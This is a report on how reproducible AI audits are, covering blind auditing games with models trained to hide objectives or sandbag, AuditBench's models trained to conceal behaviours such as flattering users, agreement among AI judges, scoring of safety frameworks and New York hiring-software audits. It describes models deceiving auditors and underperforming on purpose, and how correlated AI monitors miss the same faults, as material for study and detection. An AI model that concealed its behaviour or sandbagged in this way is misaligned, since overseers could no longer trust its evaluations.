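METR had no known correct answer to compare its estimate with. In a blind auditing game, researchers build a model with a known flaw and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. The researchers can then check whether the auditors agree with each other and whether they are right.

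In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

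This is one of the few same-site comparisons of AI auditors. Three teams separately reached the same correct answer, which is encouraging. The fourth team failed, but it differed from the others in its members as well as its access, so access may not fully explain the failure. All four teams examined the same model, which had something to find, so the game could not show whether they would have raised false alarms about a harmless one.

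*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game about "sandbagging", where a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team built five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless, and an auditing team of three or four people tried to identify which ones sandbagged.

The auditors spent 160 person-hours and classified one of five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones. Without learning their results, they then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

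Taylor and colleagues point out that they cannot estimate detection rates from a single auditing team and so few models. For the same reason, the game does not show how much a second team would have agreed with the first. If a second team had misjudged the harmless models in the same way, the two teams could have agreed on all five models and been wrong about four.

Part of the scoring relied on judgement, even though the correct answers were known. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagging model and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was sandbagging. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity, and a different referee could have given a different score.

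Repeating such games with human teams is slow, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the auditor in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor is an AI agent that questions a model and then lists ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model decides whether any of the guesses is right.

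The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. Those figures are fairly generous, because a run could count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were false, and a real audit report with that many false findings would not be very useful.

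The overall rates also don't show the large differences between behaviours. The table compares the chat-only auditor with one that could also read transcripts from Petri, another automated auditing agent. Each behaviour appears in four of the models, which gives 64 runs.

| | Chat only | Chat plus Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Found "defers to users" | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Found "animal welfare" | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
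| Success across all behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The two auditors have similar totals but find different things, so a regulator who compared only the totals would think the choice of auditor hardly mattered.

The repeated runs also give a rough estimate of the agent's repeatability. If each run had the same 17-in-64 chance of finding deference to users, two runs would agree 61% of the time, with both finding it in 7% of cases and both missing it in 54%. For animal welfare, two runs would agree 88% of the time, almost always because both had succeeded. The estimates are rough because the four models with each behaviour were probably not equally difficult. They do not measure agreement between different auditors, because Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor throughout.

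### Joint tests by safety institutes

Government institutes have also tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes:

- A pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024.
- An exercise on several languages and on cybersecurity in February 2025.
- An exercise on AI agents in July 2025.

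The researchers who compiled the list found no later exercise. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the exercise on agents. The participants were institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the participants tested two models as agents in nine languages. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then annotated it.

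Methods for testing agents are still new, and the network mainly wanted to find out what goes wrong with them, so the scores were not its main result. That aim is sensible, but it calls for a different design from a study of agreement between teams. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* refers to each institute's own language, which suggests that the institutes divided the languages between them. If so, a difference between two institutes' results could come from the language, the translation or the testers. Having two institutes test the same language separately would help to separate these causes.

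The human annotators could also see the AI judges' verdicts as they worked. This probably saved time, but people who see a verdict first are more likely to agree with it. Measured agreement between the annotators and the AI judges will therefore be higher than if the annotators had worked blind.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* classifies 29 entries, one for each institute in each exercise, by who designed the tests, whether and how the institute ran the models itself, and what kind of access it had. An institute that only scores outputs produced elsewhere is doing a same-record comparison, so it cannot find out whether a different set-up would have produced different outputs.

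### AI models as auditors

The institutes and *AuditBench* both used AI models as judges, and the institutes also wanted to find out how well such judges work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such judges agree on a question much like METR's, namely whether a model that correctly answers a hard science problem derived the answer or took a shortcut, such as guessing and then checking the guess.

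Three AI auditors examined the same sample of 300 solutions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4% of them as shortcuts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. Kappa was 0.81 between Gemini and Claude, and 0.62 for all three.

The auditors disagreed mostly because GPT-5.2 was stricter than the other two. The published percentages imply that it flagged nearly everything that either of the others flagged, about 29 in every 100 solutions, plus about 17 that neither did. The share of solutions that fail therefore depends on how the auditors' votes are combined. About 47% fail if one flag is enough, 29.5% if a majority must flag them, and 22.0% if all three must.

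Calibration affected the three auditors differently. The researchers made the instructions stricter to bring the auditors closer to human experts. GPT-5.2 then flagged 73% of solutions and its kappa with the experts was 0.20, while Gemini's and Claude's were both above 0.5. The researchers went back to an earlier version of the instructions for GPT-5.2. Anyone who calibrates a group of auditors, human or AI, should therefore check the effect on each one.

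The AI auditors also agreed with one another more than with human experts. Scientists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without seeing the AI verdicts. A panel of the AI auditors, in which no model judged its own work, matched the experts on 75.4% of solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions the experts passed. Gemini and Claude gave the same verdict on 92.5% of the solutions in their sample of 300. This comparison is approximate because the two samples may differ and the experts' sample deliberately included extra suspect solutions.

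Some of the 25% disagreement between the panel and the experts could be the experts' error. Only one expert labelled each solution, so Ren and colleagues cannot report how often two experts would agree. The experts reviewed their own labels and corrected mistakes, but this only makes each expert's own labels more consistent.

Keeping models from judging their own work is a sensible precaution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of the others'. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in four families of freely available models, where a family is a group of related models from one developer. After correction for answer quality, each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Replacing a panel of judges balanced between families with a different mix of models changed the winner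 in 18.5% of comparisons.

Awuni and colleagues also found that a judge reversed its verdict in 55.4% of cases when shown the same two answers in the opposite order. An auditor whose verdict depends on the order of the documents has poor repeatability, and comparing them with other auditors is of little use until that improves.

Agreement can be much lower when the question is vaguer. In *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two AI auditors compared successful and failed attempts to fix the same software problem and judged whether the two attempts had reached a similar point and then made different but reasonable choices. GPT-5.6 Sol found such a point in 26 of 43 cases, and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found one in 31. Only 20 cases were on both lists, and two auditors who picked 26 and 31 cases at random would have had about 19 in common. Including the cases where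 neither model found such a point, the two agreed on 26 of 43, which works out to a kappa of only about 0.13.

### When the human coders disagree

A common way to check an AI auditor is to compare it with people, but this works only if the people agree with each other. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) discovered this in *Where the Evidence Lives* when they audited Lita, an AI companion they had built for a trial with nine colleagues.

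Part of the audit required almost no judgement, so anyone with the logs would reach the same result. Lita was supposed to merge new memories with similar old ones and raise its confidence in them. The logs showed that two of its three memory stores had never done this. Across 586 entries, the confidence value had stayed at its initial 0.3.

The researchers then estimated how many entries a working version would have merged, which depended on how similar two memories had to be. They used GPT-4o to decide whether storing a new entry would be redundant given an old one. By this test, Lita would have merged 25.5% of the 184 entries in its record of its own development. When they asked instead whether both entries recorded the same specific realisation, the figure was 0.5%.

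To check the AI judge, two members of the research team separately coded 100 pairs of entries, using the same wording as the model. They agreed on 58 pairs, and kappa was 0.02. One coder marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, but they had only nine pairs in common, about as many as chance would produce. Strictness does not explain most of the disagreement, since the coder who marked fewer pairs still marked 15 that the other had rejected.

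The researchers then estimated the AI judge's error rates against each human standard and recalculated the share of entries that Lita would have merged.

| Standard | Entries merged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, uncorrected | 25.5% | None given |
| The 58 pairs on which the coders agreed | 37.5% | 22.0% to 55.7% |
| Second coder alone | 52.2% | 39.1% to 60.9% |
| First coder alone | 63.0% | 53.3% to 69.0% |

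A reader who saw only one of these rows could not tell how much the result depended on the choice of coder. The language of the instructions also mattered. The same AI judge marked 5.8% of 398 pairs (about 23) as redundant when the prompt was in Japanese and 0.3% (about 1) when it was in English.

Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that redundancy was not a stable yes-or-no property with the wording they used. They did not test whether better wording would have fixed this. Their experience suggests that auditors should have two people code a small sample before relying on any judge, human or AI. If the two people agree no more often than they would by chance, the question needs rewriting first.

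### Why similar models can agree and be wrong

When several AI auditors agree, their judgements may not be independent. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models judged how the sentences in a pair relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. For each of 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

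All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this to happen less than once. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar skill would almost never all be wrong together. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%).

Kohli summarises this as an effective number of votes:

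effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the judges make mistakes independently and 1 if they always make them together. Kohli measured r at 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

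Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" could be reasonable answers that most people didn't choose. But the models shared far more errors than the difficulty of the pairs could explain.

Models from the same family share more of their mistakes than models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, used 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different instructions. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a model from another company therefore helps more than running the same model again with a new prompt, but less than adding a fully independent judge would.

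Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to audits in which an AI model checks another AI system. Suppose each of them misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. The probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the system and the auditor each miss 10% of faults (p = 10%) and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, 4.6% get past both. With a correlation of 1, the full 10% do, because the auditor catches nothing the system missed. An independent auditor therefore catches 90% of the faults the system misses, while one with a correlation of 0.4 catches only 54%.

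Adding more auditors from the same model family may not help much. They may all miss the same faults, for instance because of a gap in that family's training.

The size of this effect in real audits is still unknown. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit using a model from the same family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They chose the inputs to that calculation themselves, and with other plausible values the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also warn that correlations from judging tasks may not carry over to audits. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to plant known faults in a system and have models from the same family and from other families audit it.

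For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend using models from several companies along with a simple program that gives the same result every time. Like the program, a person who repeats the check shares no components with the models. Neither is completely independent, though, because a program can contain its programmer's misunderstanding and a person can struggle with the same hard cases as a model.

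*Right Answer, Wrong Method* includes a solution in which a model claimed to have tested a number exhaustively and found it to be prime. The AI auditor accepted the claim, but the human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23 × 23 × 1,867. A few lines of code would also have caught the error, whereas additional AI auditors might have accepted the claim too.

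## Scoring AI companies' published safety frameworks

A published safety framework is the part of a developer's safety work on which two auditors can most easily compare their assessments. Anyone can read it without the company's permission, and a saved copy does not change when the company updates its models. Both auditors score the same text, so differences in what the company let them see do not explain their disagreements. Researchers have proposed several ways to grade these frameworks, and the frameworks matter more now that laws have begun to refer to them.

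### Sixty-five criteria and seven possible scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotes from the framework, a reason and suggestions for improvement.

The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

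- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and what measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- Risk treatment: what safeguards the company will use.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions and who checks them.

Every criterion has a short checklist. For example, one criterion is whether the framework clearly states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, as a number or a described scenario. The checklist is fixed, but the scorer has to judge how well the text satisfies it.

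| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). A company can earn full marks on some criteria in more than one way, for instance by running strong evaluations itself or having outsiders run them. The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was.

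The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers chose a demanding benchmark, so low scores are not surprising.

The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good that process is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. Two scorers could therefore agree on every criterion and still learn little about whether the company is safe.

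### Nobody measured agreement

One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another did so for governance. Two more researchers then checked that the reasons for every score were sound and the standards consistent across companies. The team revised the scores until disagreements were "minimal".

Stelling and colleagues admit that scoring involves subjective judgement and that reasonable evaluators might disagree, especially where a framework is ambiguous. But their account of the method includes no measure of agreement. The process wasn't designed to produce one, because the reviewers checked existing scores instead of scoring the frameworks separately. Reporting how many of the 780 scores the reviewers changed would still have given readers a rough idea of the disagreement.

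Having one person score every company on a criterion makes the ranking fairer, because a strict scorer is strict with everyone. Comparisons between the four groups of criteria are less reliable. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance and 39% to 54% on the other groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance score is higher because AI companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but the researcher who scored governance may instead have been more lenient.

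Small differences between companies' scores are also unreliable. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 percentage points to a company's total. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Meta's lead over Google DeepMind are each one point, so three such changes could reverse either order. OpenAI's nine-point lead over third-placed G42 is much more reliable, because removing it would take more than 20 changes in the same direction.

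G42's place deserves an independent check for a different reason. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which the researchers disclose in a footnote.

### Two scores worked through

Meta has the highest score for risk modelling, which means working out how a danger could lead to harm. In its framework, Meta commits to developing "threat scenarios pertaining to each of our catastrophic outcomes" and to mapping the chains of events that could lead to those outcomes. In one published scenario, AI carries out an entire attack on a well-protected corporate network without human help.

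Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41%, which must be an average of several scores because it is not one of the seven possible scores. They credit Meta for committing to this process and for publishing concrete scenarios. However, no company publishes how likely or severe its modelled scenarios are, and none commits to updating its risk models with the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

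A second scorer could give different marks for the same text. They might give 75% because the scenarios are detailed enough, or 50% because Meta promises to map the causal pathways but doesn't set out each step. Scorers could also disagree about severity. Meta models only outcomes that it considers catastrophic, and one scorer might accept this as a minimal statement of severity while another might reject it because it has no numbers.

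Cohere scored at most 10% on the criterion of whether a company justifies leaving certain risks out. It excludes nuclear and radiological risks, as well as risks from AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. It argues that studies of how likely these dangers are remain "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

A scorer who only wants to see a reason could reasonably give Cohere 25% or even 50%. One who wants a good reason might give 10%, because a lack of good studies doesn't show that a risk is low. The researchers say they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, which seems to favour the more generous reading. But more detail also earns a higher score, and Cohere gives little.

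OpenAI and Meta are harder to tell apart on this criterion. Both list the conditions a risk must meet to be included, and neither explains why the excluded risks fail to meet them, but only OpenAI scored above 10%.

### What published reasons let readers check

Stelling and colleagues argue that publishing the quotes and reasoning behind their scores allows others to verify and replicate the scores. It does help with verification, since a reader can look up a quote in the framework, compare the reasons for OpenAI's and Meta's scores, or recalculate the totals with different weights.

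The published tables also let readers trace the source of a mistake in the study. The summary gives 51% as the score for a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices, but the results section gives 54%. The difference comes from risk analysis, where the best achievable score is 28% in the summary and 39% in the results. Averaging the four groups gives 51% with the first figure and 54% with the second.

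Replicating a score takes more than checking the scorer's quotes and reasons. The scorer chose the quotes, so a reader who checks only those will miss any relevant passage that the scorer overlooked. A reader may also accept a score that they would not have reached themselves. Someone who finds the explanation for Cohere's 10% sensible might have accepted 25% with an equally sensible explanation.

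In a better test, a second team could score a random sample of 100 of the 780 entries without seeing the original scores or reasons. They would use only the quotes for half the entries and the complete frameworks for the other half. If agreement were much lower with the complete frameworks, the choice of passages would be an important source of disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha would be a suitable measure of agreement because the seven-point scale is ordered.

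Scoring the frameworks a second time would be far easier than repeating an embedded assessment. The 12 frameworks total a little over 100 pages, and a second scorer could probably read them faster than the researchers' suggestions and reasons for their scores, which total more than 100,000 words.

### A rubric for groups of experts

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a broader scheme in 2024. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders interpret them:

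| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders check both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Graders score the framework on each criterion from A to F, based on how fully it satisfies the criterion, how much it could improve, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. An A requires effort "clearly commensurate" with the stakes, while a B requires only that the effort appear commensurate. Two graders could easily disagree about that distinction, and Alaga and colleagues warn that graders may give inconsistent scores, particularly in the middle of the scale.

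Some of the disagreement would come from vague commitments in the frameworks, which two people can interpret differently. The rubric penalises vagueness under transparency, but graders would still have to interpret these commitments when they assess the other criteria.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to choose graders and combine their views:

- In a survey, independent experts from government, universities and civil society grade each framework separately. Ideally there would be more than 20 of them, and the organisers would report the average.
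- In a Delphi study, experts fill in the survey, see the combined grades and anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can then change their grades.
- In an audit, a company commissions experts or assembles a group of them, and gives them access to confidential information and staff.

The survey is best for measuring reproducibility because participants grade independently, and Alaga and colleagues suggest reporting the variance of the grades. A Delphi study could also measure it, but only from the first-round grades, which participants give before the workshop. Agreement may be higher after the workshop because participants have heard better arguments or because they have followed a prominent expert. Organisers should therefore publish the grades from both rounds.

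An audit would help most with questions that auditors can't answer from the published text, such as whether staff have the resources to carry out the framework. But auditors might disagree because they interviewed different people.

The paper grades only invented frameworks, so it provides no data on agreement. The rubric's overview table also needs correcting before use because it gives the indicators for clarity and comprehensiveness the same question. The main text has the right wording.

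### A panel that sets its own weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies a similar idea. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence covering 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks.

The institute's staff collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a company survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They arranged it in grading sheets with a common scale. Each reviewer gave every company one grade in each area they were assigned, and decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

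This is close to a same-record comparison, and the institute already has the data to measure how closely reviewers agree. However, it keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of their spread. Google DeepMind's C for its safety framework could mean that every reviewer gave it a C, or that half gave it a B and half a D. Publishing the spread for each grade would show the difference without naming reviewers.

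The reviewers' comments show some disagreement about how to interpret missing evidence. All had the same evidence on governance, but some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

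Not every reviewer graded every area, which makes the areas hard to compare. "Existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI, received the lowest grades. The companies may well be weakest there, but the reviewers who graded it may also have been stricter.

One reviewer's judgement can decide a close grade. OpenAI's average is 2.28, which the results table lists as a C and the text as a C+. The C is consistent with the other companies' grades, since Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ despite being closer to the 2.7 needed for a B−. OpenAI therefore missed a C+ by 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded an area and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 1/42, or about 0.024, just enough for a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent decline could depend on a single grade. The panel also gained a member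 between the two editions.

### Comparing the rankings

Five companies appear in both sets of results.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings of safety frameworks differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues noticed that their ranking differed in the same way from an earlier edition of the index and from the AI Lab Watch ranking, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They explain that they score only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while the other rankings also count things like safety research. They also note that Google DeepMind's framework often uses discretionary phrases.

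That explains the overall grades better than the framework grades, because the institute's framework section uses SaferAI's indicators. Weighting could explain the rest. In the SaferAI study, Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on risk treatment, 27% to 20%, but Meta is ahead in the other three groups. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other groups for 20% each, the same scores would produce the opposite order, with Google DeepMind ahead by 21.8% to 21.0%.

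The two groups also scored different versions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues used Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, before the institute's panel began grading. Google DeepMind had also expanded its framework by the time of the latest index. To find out how much the choice of judges affects the scores, both groups would have to score the same versions with the same criteria and weights.

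Two random orders of five companies would match as closely as these rankings only about 4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the similarity. But the similarity is not independent confirmation either, because SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind its own assessments. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked an important passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers could easily have missed it too.

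## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Scoring a safety framework takes judgement on almost every criterion. New York City tried to leave much less to auditors of hiring software by prescribing the calculation. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

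These are discrimination audits, not tests of severe risk. They matter here because they show how much agreement a fixed formula can produce.

### The calculation

The auditor compares men with women, then racial and ethnic groups with one another, then combined groups such as Hispanic women and white men. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines two quantities:

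selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects / people in the group who apply

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

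Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. The rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on audit results.

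The audit therefore has no official pass or fail, but some auditors add their own. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

### Which tools the law covers

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a company gives the software's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and two other criteria 30% each, the law covers that tool. Another company could use the same software, give the score 30% and an interview 40%, and need no audit. Real hiring decisions rarely have such exact weights, so two lawyers could easily disagree about whether the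 law covers the same company's tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied the law's first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

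The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published a bias audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

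Even finding the reports took some judgement, since only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. In the first round, the researchers assigned each employer to two students, so they could use their records to measure how often two people searching the same website find the same document.

The tools with published audits are probably not typical of those in use. Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

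### Which data the auditor uses

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. They can use test data if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the rule gives no minimum number. In its examples, six months of one agency's records are too few and three years of an employer's records are enough. An auditor with 18 months of records has to decide which example is closer.

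Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Most of the reports (75%) used historical data, and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the data source for the other 9%.

One audit used test data in which a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. A second auditor who did the same with a large enough sample would also find little difference between groups, but neither auditor would have learned anything about the tool.

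Auditors can also pool historical data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. An invented example shows how much this can hide:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

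Employer B could publish a ratio of 0.94, while an auditor who used only Employer B's records would report 0.40. Both audits would comply with the rule. Such differences are plausible because employers set different cut-off scores for the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues say it was often impossible to tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit.

Pooling can also make one result look like several that independently confirm each other. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the figures were identical. Gerchick and colleagues think these reports probably include results from the same analyses.

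### Which groups count

The auditor can leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and this choice can determine whether the audit reports a ratio below the four-fifths threshold. The city rule's own example has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race, and the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. If the auditor leaves that ratio out, the lowest one reported is 0.806, for Black men.

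Allowing the exclusion makes sense because one more selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. The illustration has only 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selects seven. Selecting an eighth would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

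Auditors also differ over which group to use as the benchmark. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes produced a benchmark that wasn't the most selected group. In another audit, the auditor seems to have considered only groups that made up more than 2% of the data when choosing the benchmark.

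The choice of benchmark group can move a result across the 0.80 threshold. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 if the small group is the benchmark and 0.84 if white applicants are.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't disclose their sex or race. The auditor must report how many such applicants there are but leaves them out of the calculation. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

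To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The earlier example of 100 men and 100 women could also include 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.00.

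Leaving out people of unknown sex or race can change the ratio more for smaller groups. The city's example leaves out 250 such people. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the ratio for women would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. If they were all Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%. The researchers doubt that assumption too, since people who withhold this information may differ from those who give it. Both figures show that whether a tool's impact ratio falls below 0.8 can depend on people the audit leaves out, but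 they don't measure how many tools discriminate.

Auditors could reduce this uncertainty by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law doesn't require. If the tool had selected 9 of the 20 in the small example, and the men's rate were held at 50%, the possible range of the women's impact ratio would narrow from 0.67–1.00 to 0.72–0.90.

### What the formula makes reproducible

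Two auditors who use the same table of applicants and the same benchmark should get the same ratios. The law also requires employers to publish the number of applicants and the selection rates, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

The city's illustration contains a mistake. Its table for race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selects 204, but its table for combined groups lists 395, of whom the tool selects 172. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the gap, because the race table has only 13 more applicants but 32 more selections. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 using the race table's figures and 0.84 using the combined table's. An advantage of a fixed formula with published counts is that readers can find such errors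 with simple arithmetic.

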